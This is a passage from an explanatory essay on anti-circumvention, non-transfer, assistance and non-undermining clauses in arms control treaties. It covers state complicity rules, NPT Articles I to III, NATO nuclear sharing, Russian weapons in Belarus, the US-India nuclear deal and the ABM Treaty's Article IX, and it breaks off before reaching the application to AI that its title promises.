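# Anti-circumvention, non-transfer and non-undermining clauses in arms control treaties, and how to write them for AI

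## What these clauses do and why treaties need them

Arms control treaties limit which weapons their parties may build, hold or deploy. Many also contain articles against evasion, which forbid a party from giving the weapon to another state, helping others build it, or getting around the limits through an ally. Treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defences, chemical weapons and landmines have such articles, as do the draft AI treaties of 2025 and 2026.

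A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong without these clauses. Norland and Sudland sign a treaty under which neither may produce, possess or deploy a certain missile. Norland then sends money and drawings to Tarnia, an ally that never signed. Tarnia builds the missile and stations it within range of Sudland. Sudland now faces the threat it signed the treaty to remove, but neither country has broken the treaty, because Norland has not produced, possessed or deployed the missile itself and Tarnia is not bound by the ban.

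General international law, meaning the rules that apply regardless of what a particular treaty contains, would give Sudland very little help.

### The gap in the general rules

The first case is Tarnia. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Article 35 allows an obligation for a non-party (a state that has not joined the treaty) only if the parties meant to create one and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. Hardly anyone disputes the principle. A later convention repeats Article 34 almost word for word, and according to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, argued mainly about the rule's consequences and exceptions. The most important way around the rule here is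 customary international law, because a ban that has become customary binds even states that never signed a treaty. A new weapons ban between two states does not have that status.

So Norland and Sudland can only bind each other in their dealings with Tarnia, since no article they write can bind Tarnia itself. All articles against evasion work this way, by restricting how the treaty's own parties deal with outsiders.

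Norland is the more promising target, because international law does have a general rule on complicity. It is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held in 2007 that the rule had become customary law. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, breaks it down into four conditions:

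- The state must give actual aid or assistance. Weapons, money, technical help, intelligence and the use of territory all qualify; encouragement and moral support do not.
- The aid must contribute significantly to the wrongful act.
- The state must have the required state of mind, which means knowledge and perhaps also intent.
- The act must be one that would also be wrongful if the assisting state did it itself.

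All four presuppose that the state receiving the help commits "an internationally wrongful act". Tarnia breaks no obligation by building the missile, so there is no wrongful act for Norland to assist. Sudland's complaint therefore fails, even though Norland paid for everything, knew everything and wanted the result. Article 17, on a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act, has the same precondition.

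The fourth condition also leaves a gap for states that the treaty does not bind. Suppose Tarnia ships finished missiles to Norland. Norland breaches the treaty by possessing them, and Tarnia has helped. But possessing them would not be wrongful for Tarnia, so Tarnia is not responsible for helping. In Moynihan's human rights example, China would bear no responsibility under Article 16 for helping the United Kingdom violate rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that neither customary law nor China's own treaties protect.

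The requirement of a significant contribution also limits Article 16, even between states that have both signed. Moynihan contrasts an air base where bombers refuel on their way to an unlawful attack, which probably meets the threshold, with ten police jeeps that free up other jeeps for abuses elsewhere, which probably do not. Much of the foreign help a weapons programme receives is more like the jeeps. For example, a grant for civilian research that lets the recipient move its own engineers to the missile would be hard to bring under Article 16.

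### What the helper must know, and whether it must intend

If Tarnia had also signed the treaty, its missile would breach it and Norland's money would aid that breach. The argument would then be about what Norland knew or intended.

Article 16 requires "knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". According to Moynihan, actual knowledge, near-certainty or wilful blindness is enough. A government is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids learning of illegality despite credible evidence. Most commentators add that the government must know of the specific illegality, not just that it is, for example, supplying certain weapons to a certain state.

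Negligence is not enough to make a state responsible under Article 16. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed covering a state that "knows or should have known" the circumstances, but the Commission did not take up the proposal. Article 16 therefore creates no general duty to make enquiries before helping. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), written by scholars, do treat the knowledge requirement as met when a state "knew or should have known" the circumstances. This is more a proposal for how the law should develop than a description of what governments have accepted, so a treaty drafter shouldn't rely on it.

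Intent is more contested. Article 16 does not mention it, but the Commission's official commentary requires that the aid be given "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act and that the relevant state organ intended that result. Opponents of an intent requirement argue that the text should prevail over the commentary, particularly as the Commission never debated the discrepancy in plenary, and that few assisting states would meet so strict a test. Supporters point out that the Commission repeated the requirement in its 2011 commentary on international organizations, and that most governments leaned towards it during the drafting. They also fear that a test of knowledge alone would deter ordinary cooperation between states. On the whole, Moynihan favours requiring intent.

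How much this matters depends on what "intent" means, which the commentary leaves open. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person counts as intending a consequence if the person "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". If states borrowed that definition, knowing that a consequence was nearly certain would count as intent, which would resolve most of the dispute. If intent means purpose, Norland can easily defend itself by saying that it paid Tarnia to strengthen an alliance and that the missile was Tarnia's idea.

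Germany used this defence in 2024, when Nicaragua took it to the ICJ over German arms exports to Israel, alleging complicity in genocide and in violations of the laws of war in Gaza. Pleading for Germany, Peters (2024), in *Lack of plausibility*, argued that complicity requires both knowledge and an intention to facilitate the wrongful act, and that Nicaragua had shown neither. Just Security's article on the case, *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2025), mentions only knowledge when it states the rule. Lawyers therefore still state the basic test differently, more than twenty years after the Commission finished its work.

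The case also illustrates a procedural obstacle, the Monetary Gold principle, under which the ICJ will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state absent from the proceedings. Germany argues that Nicaragua's claims require such a ruling on Israel. Just Security's article rejects that argument for most of the claims, but concedes that a claim resting on the general rule about aid would at least have to wait until the Court decides South Africa's separate case against Israel. The hearings on Germany's objections ended on 10 September 2026 (McIntyre 2026, *Schrödinger's Breach*).

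An express treaty clause avoids most of these difficulties because it makes the transfer or the help a breach in its own right, whether or not Tarnia did anything wrong. The drafters can also decide what knowledge or intent a breach requires. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which Peters quoted to the Court, sets two tests, and neither depends on what the exporter wanted. It bans an arms transfer if the exporting state has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. Where that ban does not apply, it still forbids exports that carry an "overriding risk" of serious violations.

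### When a private group or company does the work

Norland might use a company or an armed group instead of Tarnia's government. The relevant rule is then Article 8 of the same 2001 Articles, which treats the conduct of private persons as a state's own if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct at issue.

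Courts have applied this strictly. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its support of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, including heavy financing. But it declined to treat the contras' own acts in general as American acts, because that would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in question. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", though it was deciding a different issue, whether an armed conflict was international, in the trial of an individual.

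A company's conduct is even harder to attribute to a state. International law treats a corporation as separate from its owner, even when the owner is a government, so ownership alone does not make the firm's conduct the state's. An accusing state has to show that the firm was exercising public powers, or that the government used its ownership to bring about the particular result. If a Norland state enterprise opened a missile plant in Tarnia, Sudland would need evidence of what Norland's ministry told the company's board.

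Article 16 does not obviously fill this gap, because it concerns aid to "another State". Lawyers writing for Just Security about partner forces in armed conflict had to ask whether the rule extends to organized armed groups.

### Four routes of evasion

Norland's options come down to four, which it can combine:

- **Territory.** Norland keeps the weapon in its own hands but puts it on foreign soil. A total ban on possession already covers this. A treaty that limits only what a party may deploy at home, or in a particular region, does not.
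- **Ally.** Another state builds or holds the weapon, with Norland's help.
- **Proxy.** Norland acts through a company, a group or a state that does for it what it may not do itself.
- **Component or design.** Norland hands over something less than the weapon: parts, drawings, test data, software or trained people. When no object crosses a border, this is an intangible transfer.

The last of these is the hardest to draft, because the treaty has to limit which parts the ban covers. In arms control, a "component" is usually a part that the treaty names and limits. If the treaty lists a guidance unit, that unit is a component, but the bolts and chips inside it probably are not, so a party could ship them unless another article forbade it.

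### Four kinds of clause

Sudland could also fairly argue that Norland had violated Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, which requires states to perform treaties in good faith. States still wanted explicit clauses, because Article 26 does not list the acts it forbids and each government would judge its own conduct.

The broadest kind of express text is the anti-circumvention clause, which forbids a party to evade the treaty's limits indirectly. SALT II, the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, rules out circumvention "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". On its face, this wording covers all four routes, including ones that nobody had thought of at signature. But it leaves the parties to argue over what counts as circumvention. They could disagree, for example, about whether the clause stops Norland from selling Tarnia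 a rocket engine that would also suit a satellite launcher.

A non-transfer clause is narrower and more definite. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, a US-Soviet agreement on missile defences whose text Russian Life (2012) reprints, each party undertakes "not to transfer to other States" the systems that the treaty limits, or their components. The same article forbids deploying them outside national territory, so a party cannot evade the limits by basing systems abroad. The article does not mention drawings or know-how. Such a clause is specific enough that a party can tell fairly easily whether it has complied and what the clause leaves open.

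Negotiators have included both the broad non-circumvention clause and the narrower non-transfer clause, rather than treating them as substitutes. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), a US-Soviet working draft, gives each its own article.

The assistance ban governs the helper's conduct. Its standard wording, common in humanitarian disarmament treaties, forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" others to do what the treaty prohibits its parties from doing. The ban applies even if the recipient has no obligation of its own to breach, which removes the main weakness of Article 16. It also covers encouragement, which Article 16 does not. However, its outer limits are uncertain, because a party that trains, supplies or fights alongside a non-party's army may be assisting with everything that army does, or only with some of it.

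A non-undermining clause forbids acts or new commitments that would weaken the treaty. States have mostly adopted a limited form that covers only new commitments. In the ABM Treaty, each party promises "not to assume any international obligations which would conflict with this Treaty". If Norland signed an alliance pact promising Tarnia the missile, signing the pact would be a breach even if the missile had not been shipped. But if Norland delivered the missile without first promising it, this limited form would not apply, and Sudland would need one of the other clauses.

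### Settling what a clause means

Whichever clause the parties choose, they will at some point disagree about what it means. One common tool for handling this is the agreed statement, a text in which the parties jointly record their interpretation of an article. The National Academies' *SALT II Treaty* prints these statements beneath the articles they explain. An agreed statement could settle in advance whether the rocket engine counts. A government's unilateral statement of its interpretation does not by itself bind the other parties.

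The other is the consultative commission, where the parties raise and discuss questions of compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union created one, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972. Such a body cannot issue rulings. If Sudland raised the issue of Tarnia's missile there, Norland could explain itself, hand over information, stop the payments or refuse to do any of these. If it refused, Sudland would have to put up with the missile, press Norland by other means or leave the treaty.

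## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bans on nuclear transfer and assistance

Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a single sentence that contains both a non-transfer clause and an assistance ban. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force in March 1970 and now has 191 parties.

Article I of the NPT binds nuclear-weapon states, and Article II binds all other parties. Article IX(3), in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All others count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, including India and Pakistan, although both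 have since built nuclear weapons.

### Articles I and II, phrase by phrase

In the first half of Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices "to any recipient whatsoever". The recipient need not be a state, so the ban covers an alliance, a joint fleet, a company or an armed group. It also covers transfers among the five nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may not give Britain a finished warhead. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) points out that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had barred transfers only "to another country". A lawyer could argue that an alliance is not a country, and the Soviet Union spent much of the 1960s trying to rule that argument out.

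The treaty bans transfer "directly, or indirectly", so a state can't get around the ban by using a middleman. The first US draft, from August 1965, mentioned only one indirect route, through a military alliance, but the final text covers all of them.

The ban also covers transferring "control over such weapons", which applies when the owner keeps the weapon but someone else is able to fire it. The treaty does not define control. The closest thing to a definition is in a letter from President Lyndon Johnson to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1966, quoted in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017). Johnson wrote that proliferation occurs when a non-nuclear nation gets its own nuclear capability, or the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without an existing nuclear power's explicit agreement at the time. By this test, the United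 States has not transferred control as long as it has to approve each launch.

In the second half of Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. "In any way" covers parts, drawings, test data, training and money. It also covers minor help, unlike the general rule on complicity, which requires the help to be significant. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the treaty does not bar it from building nuclear weapons, but China would breach Article I by helping it do so.

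Taken literally, "in any way" would also forbid training a foreign student in reactor physics. Article IV excludes that reading, because it preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for it. The words "in any way" therefore can't separate helping a power station from helping a weapons programme, and Article I has no test of knowledge or intent that would.

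Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to manufacture them, and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in manufacturing them.

### Who may still help whom

Articles I and II do not match exactly. Article I's ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states and binds only the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

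| Helper | Recipient | Does Article I or II forbid help in making nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon state | Another nuclear-weapon state | No |
| Nuclear-weapon state | Any non-nuclear-weapon state, party or not | Yes, Article I forbids giving it |
| Non-nuclear party | Nuclear-weapon state | No |
| Non-nuclear party | Another non-nuclear party | Article II forbids receiving it; neither article expressly forbids giving it |
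| Non-nuclear party | Non-party such as Pakistan | Not expressly |

The first row has mattered a great deal in practice. The NPT bars the United States from giving Britain a finished warhead but allows it to help Britain build one. The two countries have therefore been able to continue the exchange of warhead design information that they began under a bilateral agreement in 1958.

The last two rows look more like an oversight. Suppose that a non-nuclear party sells weapon drawings to another non-nuclear party. The buyer breaches Article II, and the seller may be responsible under the general rule on complicity. If the buyer is not a party to the treaty, that rule does not help. The remaining argument is that the seller has acted in bad faith towards a treaty whose purpose is to stop such weapons spreading, which is reasonable but uncomfortable to depend on. The UN Security Council dealt with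 part of the problem in Resolution 1540 of 2004, after the exposure of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

### Conditional supply under Article III(2)

Article III(2) binds every party, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. It allows nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes, but only if the nuclear material is under safeguards. These are the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion to weapons.

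The condition applies to two kinds of export. The first is "source or special fissionable material". Source material is roughly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is roughly enriched uranium and plutonium. The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, such as a fuel-reprocessing plant. The condition does not cover a general-purpose machine tool, even if the buyer plans to make centrifuge parts with it. It also does not cover drawings or advice, because they are not equipment or material.

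The safeguards apply to nuclear material. According to the US State Department's official history of the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted the text to say "activities" rather than "materials", because the IAEA inspected facilities as well as materials. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who led the US side, replied that it was the materials that could be made into bombs, and that the US wording would still let inspectors into the places that stored or used them.

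For non-nuclear parties the distinction matters little, since Article III(1) puts all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards anyway. Non-parties have made no such promise, but if a supplier sells them uranium, Article III(2) requires safeguards on that uranium and on whatever they make from it. It does not mention uranium the buyer mines at home, which became the central issue in the US nuclear deal with India.

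### A NATO fleet and the wording of Article I

The United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Western Europe in 1954. In December 1957 NATO agreed to establish a stockpile of warheads there, which would stay in American custody until the US president released them for allied forces to use in a war. The Soviet Union had just launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Europeans wondered whether the United States would still defend them if Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Several governments considered building their own bombs. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. Both superpowers worried most about West Germany acquiring them.

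Washington's remedy was the multilateral force (MLF), a jointly run NATO nuclear force that it proposed to its allies in December 1960. In the first version, the United States would assign the alliance five submarines with Polaris missiles. Kennedy later switched to surface ships with crews drawn from several countries. The US president would keep a veto over firing the missiles. American officials saw the MLF as a way to give West Germany a say and so keep it from wanting its own bomb. Soviet officials thought it would lead to a West German bomb. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, explained in 1963 that the members might begin by deciding unanimously and later switch to majority voting, which would end the American veto.

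The first treaty drafts reflected this dispute. The US draft of August 1965 forbade transfers into "the national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a fleet under collective control. The Soviet draft of September 1965 would have denied non-nuclear states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons", which would have ruled out the MLF. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought the Soviet wording would also prohibit NATO's existing arrangements, but he saw a possible deal in which the Soviets would drop that wording in exchange for the US giving up the fleet.

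In November 1965 the UN General Assembly voted 93 to none to call for a treaty without "loop-holes" that would let states proliferate "directly or indirectly". By then the MLF had poor prospects, because France opposed it, Britain had proposed a rival scheme, and Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept it. McNamara offered the allies a role in nuclear planning instead. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of jointly owned weapons.

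US and Soviet negotiators wrote most of Articles I and II in New York in the last week of September 1966. What each side gave up is the best evidence of what the final words mean. By Alberque's account, the Soviet side dropped:

- the ban on "participation in" nuclear arrangements;
- the ban on "access" to nuclear weapons;
- a ban on passing on information about using them, which would have stopped training;
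- a ban on their "emplacement" on allied territory.

In return, the Americans accepted a ban on transfers to groups of states, which ruled out the MLF. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also conceded that the treaty should list only what it prohibited and should cover warheads, not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. Both sides agreed that it would not govern control of the weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". In October Gromyko confirmed that the draft would not ban consultation among allies, though he reserved the right to raise the issue again.

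Alberque was a NATO official when he wrote this history, and he relies heavily on American records. Selezneva, writing for the Russian research institute PIR Center, describes the same bargain but says that Moscow "allegedly" agreed to treat limited nuclear sharing as compatible with the treaty. There is therefore little doubt that a bargain was made, but it is debatable whether the Soviet Union accepted NATO's arrangements as lawful or just stopped objecting to them.

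### The answers of 1967

West Germany wanted to know exactly what Moscow had understood. In January 1967 its diplomats put twelve detailed questions to Foster. The US government reduced them to four, discussed its answers with the NATO allies, and on 28 April handed the text to the Soviet co-chairman of the disarmament talks in Geneva. The answers, which Alberque prints in full, were these:

- **What may states transfer?** The treaty prohibits the transfer of bombs and warheads and of control over them. It does not prohibit the transfer of delivery vehicles, or control over those, if no bombs or warheads go with them.
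- **May NATO members plan together for nuclear defence?** The treaty does not deal with this, provided that no weapons or control over them change hands.
- **May the United States deploy its weapons on allied territory?** The treaty does not deal with this either, because the weapons stay under US ownership and control. That would change only after a decision to go to war, when "the treaty would no longer be controlling".
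- **Could Europe unite if one of the uniting states had nuclear weapons?** Yes. A new federal state could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France if it ran its own defence and its foreign policy on external security. A looser multilateral body could not receive the weapons.

The Soviet delegation took the document without comment, as the Americans had hoped. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told colleagues that unchallenged US statements would leave Washington in a strong position, but that a public contradiction would give opponents of the treaty in Germany and Italy a pretext. *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, a US briefing paper from March 1967, conceded that the Soviets could not be expected to say publicly that NATO's arrangements were acceptable. The answers went into the US congressional record on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature.

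The answers resemble an interpretive declaration, which is one state's own account of what a treaty means. They are not an agreed statement, because only one side stated this reading. Under the rule now in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a document is part of the context for interpreting a treaty if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty. NATO governments can argue that the Soviet Union accepted the answers by staying silent. That is a good argument against Russia, but it is less convincing against the many governments that had no part in the exchange.

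### The challenge to nuclear sharing

NATO nuclear sharing continues on the basis of these answers. The United States stations nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023). US forces hold the bombs in peacetime, and allied air forces train to deliver them in a war.

During the Cold War, Soviet criticism of nuclear sharing was muted. Selezneva writes that Moscow thought sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but Moscow kept a large nuclear force on its allies' territory, without giving them access to the weapons. It withdrew these weapons as the Cold War ended, leaving only the United States with bombs in other countries, and Russia's complaints became much louder. In 2014 Russia began calling sharing a violation. At the 2015 Review Conference, one of the parties' five-yearly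 reviews of the treaty, the Russian delegation argued that NATO breached Articles I and II by training servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and by including those states in planning.

This reading of the text is weak, because training and planning transfer neither a weapon nor control over one, and the Soviet negotiators gave up the phrases that would have banned them. Pacific Forum (2025) uses Alberque's research to make this argument against a Chinese report that also calls nuclear sharing a breach.

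NATO's position on wartime use is harder to defend. If the US president released a bomb to a Belgian pilot, Belgium, a non-nuclear-weapon state, would seem to be receiving a nuclear weapon. The United States holds that the treaty would no longer apply by then. But the treaty contains no wartime exception, and a party that wants to leave must give three months' notice under Article X. The exception therefore rests on the negotiating record, which is not entirely consistent. Rusk and Gromyko talked about a general war in 1966, while the 1967 answer refers to any "decision" to go to war. A single nuclear strike in a limited conflict would fit the 1967 wording but might not fit what Rusk and Gromyko discussed.

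Many non-aligned states have objected on broader grounds. In one working paper, quoted by the Acronym Institute, they called on parties to refrain from nuclear sharing "under any kind of security arrangements". At a preparatory meeting in 2024, one delegation argued that sharing "ran counter to the spirit and objectives of the Treaty", according to a United Nations summary record. A state that appeals to the treaty's spirit at least partly concedes that its text permits sharing. States that wanted an explicit ban on hosting another country's weapons put one in the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which NATO's members have not joined.

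Italy has replied to the broader objection by arguing that sharing has reduced its allies' incentive to build their own bombs, and that no NATO member has acquired an arsenal since the treaty entered into force (Dall'Arche, 2026, *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). This fits with what American officials were trying to achieve in the 1960s, but the record cannot show how much of the restraint is due to sharing. The treaty itself, American pressure and the alliance's general protection also discouraged allies from building bombs.

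### Russian weapons in Belarus

In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, a non-nuclear party to the NPT, and in June Russia announced that deployment had begun. Putin said this was consistent with Russia's non-proliferation obligations because Russia would keep control of the weapons, and that the United States had been doing the same with its allies for decades. Russia had also helped adapt Belarusian aircraft to carry the weapons, and Putin announced training for their crews. NATO's spokesperson called the comparison with NATO misleading and said the allies respected their international commitments.

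Russia's position is harder to reconcile with its past statements, because in 2015 it called training a non-nuclear ally's crews a violation. *2026 NPT Review Conference*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls it ironic that Russia still criticises nuclear sharing in Europe while keeping weapons in Belarus.

NATO members also have a consistency problem, though a smaller one. If the US answers of 1967 are right, a nuclear power may put weapons that it owns and controls on an ally's soil, and Russia may do so in Belarus. NATO governments can still call the deployment dangerous. *The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as a Narrative Battleground* (Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete, 2026), which NATO's staff helped to fund, takes this approach and lists the deployment among the Russian actions that have made the nuclear order less stable. NATO governments can also fairly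 point out that their arrangements were known before the treaty existed and Belarus's were not. But the US answers depended on the absence of any transfer, not on how old an arrangement was.

ICAN condemned both deployments and proposed that, if they did not end promptly, the parties vote at the next review conference on whether the treaty permits any nuclear sharing.

### Silence at the 2026 Review Conference

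No such vote took place when the parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. In its national report for the conference, Russia described European sharing as a threat to its security, a complaint that IDSA did not find in the 2020 report. China had submitted a working paper, which IDSA reads as support for Russia's stance, asking the states involved in sharing to be more transparent and to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. France's president had also given the parties something new to argue about less than two months earlier, when he announced a "forward deterrence" plan that extended nuclear cooperation to eight European partners (Sethi and Samudra, 2026).

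The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to find wording that everyone could accept. His revised draft of 13 May only noted "ongoing discussion" about "longstanding and evolving" nuclear-sharing arrangements and recommended dialogue on Articles I and II. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that several NATO states objected even to this. They argued that sharing was older than the treaty and consistent with its letter, and some wanted the document to credit sharing with preventing proliferation. The third revision only acknowledged that such arrangements existed. The fourth dropped the subject, along with earlier expressions of concern about possible new arrangements.

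Viet did not put any document forward for adoption, making this the third review conference in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. That dispute contributed more to the failure than sharing did. Even a successful conference would not have settled whether sharing is lawful, because the text that came closest to adoption did not mention it. The NPT has no consultative commission or court of its own, and its review conferences try to work by consensus, so a state that practises sharing can effectively veto any finding that sharing is unlawful.

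### The US-India deal and substitutable supplies

Disputes over nuclear sharing concern the first half of Article I. The US-India nuclear deal of 2005 to 2008 raised a difficult question about the second half, which is whether a country assists a weapons programme by supplying fuel that the programme never uses.

India never joined the NPT. It first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to assist its weapons programme. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to open civil nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards. India's plan of March 2006 listed 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction,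 as civil. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, exempted India from its rule that buyers must have safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The US Congress approved the cooperation agreement a few weeks later.

Fuel sold for the 14 reactors would be under safeguards, as Article III(2) requires, but critics objected that it would free domestic uranium for weapons. For example, a country that mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and burns 250 in its power stations has 50 left for weapons. If it imports 150 tonnes for the power stations, inspectors can confirm that every imported gram stays there, but the stations then need only 100 tonnes of domestic uranium, which leaves 200 for weapons.

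India's uranium shortage made this a practical concern. In 2006 the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana estimated that India was producing about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, while its unsafeguarded reactors and weapons programme together needed about 475. India was making up the difference from old stocks. Without imports, it would eventually have had to mine more or choose between producing electricity and producing plutonium. In December 2005 the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who supported the deal, had advised the government to classify as many reactors as possible as civil, run them on imported uranium and save India's own for weapons.

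The Bush administration replied that it was not helping the weapons programme. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Senate in April 2006 that nothing supplied under the deal would enhance India's military capacity or add to its stockpile. Supporters also argued that India had plenty of uranium for a larger arsenal even without imports. Ashley Tellis, an analyst who had advised the administration, put India's reserves at about 78,000 tonnes, far more than its reactors and any plausible arsenal would use.

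Tellis was counting ore in the ground, while the physicists were counting what India could mine and mill in a year, so both can be right. If they are, India faced a temporary shortage that new mines would eventually have ended, and imports eased it in the meantime. How much the imports helped the weapons programme depends on how long the shortage would have lasted and on how much more plutonium India wanted, which nobody outside its government knew.

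Congress responded with a reporting requirement in the Hyde Act of 2006, which authorised the deal. The president had to estimate each year how much uranium India had mined, how much of it had probably gone to weapons, and whether imports had affected the rate of weapons production. Some critics had asked for a stronger condition, that India stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons before it received any fuel. That would have dealt with substitution directly by limiting the whole military programme instead of tracking the imported uranium. India refused to stop, and the deal went ahead without the condition.

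## The ABM Treaty's ban on missile defences abroad and in other hands

The NPT's assistance ban is so broad that critics of the US-India deal could apply it to uranium that never left a power station. The narrower non-transfer clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 covers interceptor missiles, their launchers and certain radars, so most disputes about the clause were about whether an item was on that list.

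The treaty limited defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles with which the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. Both governments expected that if one built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Article I therefore banned nationwide defences. Article III allowed each side two small sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but took it out of active service in 1976, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*.

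### Article IX, Agreed Statement G and Article X

In Article IX, each party promises not to transfer ABM systems or their components "to other States" and not to deploy them "outside its national territory". The full text is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972).

The ban on deployment abroad added little to Article III, which already forbade deployment anywhere except the permitted sites. It would have mattered more if the parties had later amended Article III to allow extra sites. The ban also did not stop testing abroad. During the negotiations the United States named as one of its two test ranges Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, which was then part of a UN trust territory that it administered. The two governments evidently did not regard testing there as deployment.

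The ban on transfer was new, but it was much narrower than the NPT's because it covered only transfers to other states and did not mention indirect ones. It also restricted only the giver, so the United States was free to buy missile defence technology from an ally. Most importantly, Article IX did not ban assistance. A party that paid for another state's missile defence, or trained that state's engineers, would not obviously have transferred anything.

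Agreed Statement G, which the two delegations initialled on the day the treaty was signed, records their shared understanding that Article IX also forbids supplying another country with "technical descriptions or blueprints specially worked out" for building ABM systems or their components (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). The words "specially worked out" mean that coverage depends on a document's purpose. The ban clearly covers production drawings for an ABM interceptor, but it does not cover a research paper on infrared sensors or a drawing of an air-defence radar, even if an engineer could learn a good deal from the drawing about building an ABM radar. It is unclear whether the ban covers spoken advice or test data.

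The United States did not want these rules applied to other weapons. On 18 April 1972 its delegation stated that Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive arms, where transfer was "a far more complex issue". The Soviet Union nevertheless tried to include the blueprint language in SALT II.

Article X, the treaty's non-undermining clause, covers only new obligations that conflict with the treaty. It does not cover a promise that takes effect only if the treaty ends, or one that both governments describe as merely political.

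### What counted as a component

Article II defines an ABM system by its function, as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An interceptor or radar counts if its owner built and deployed it "for an ABM role", or if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Two equally powerful radars could therefore differ in legal status if only one had guided an interceptor in a test.

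A good deal of useful equipment was outside this definition:

- **Parts of a component.** An infrared seeker goes into an interceptor but is not itself an interceptor.
- **Adjuncts.** This was the negotiators' name for devices that help a radar or interceptor without being able to replace it.
- **Systems built for another job.** These include early-warning radars, air defences and theatre missile defences, which protect troops or cities against shorter-range missiles.

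Lasers and other new weapons caused a separate dispute. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that Article II's list was complete and that "components" therefore meant only the technologies of 1972. It wanted to test new weapons in space, which Article V otherwise forbade. But Article IX uses the same term, so on this reading the United States could also have given an ally a laser designed to shoot down Soviet missiles.

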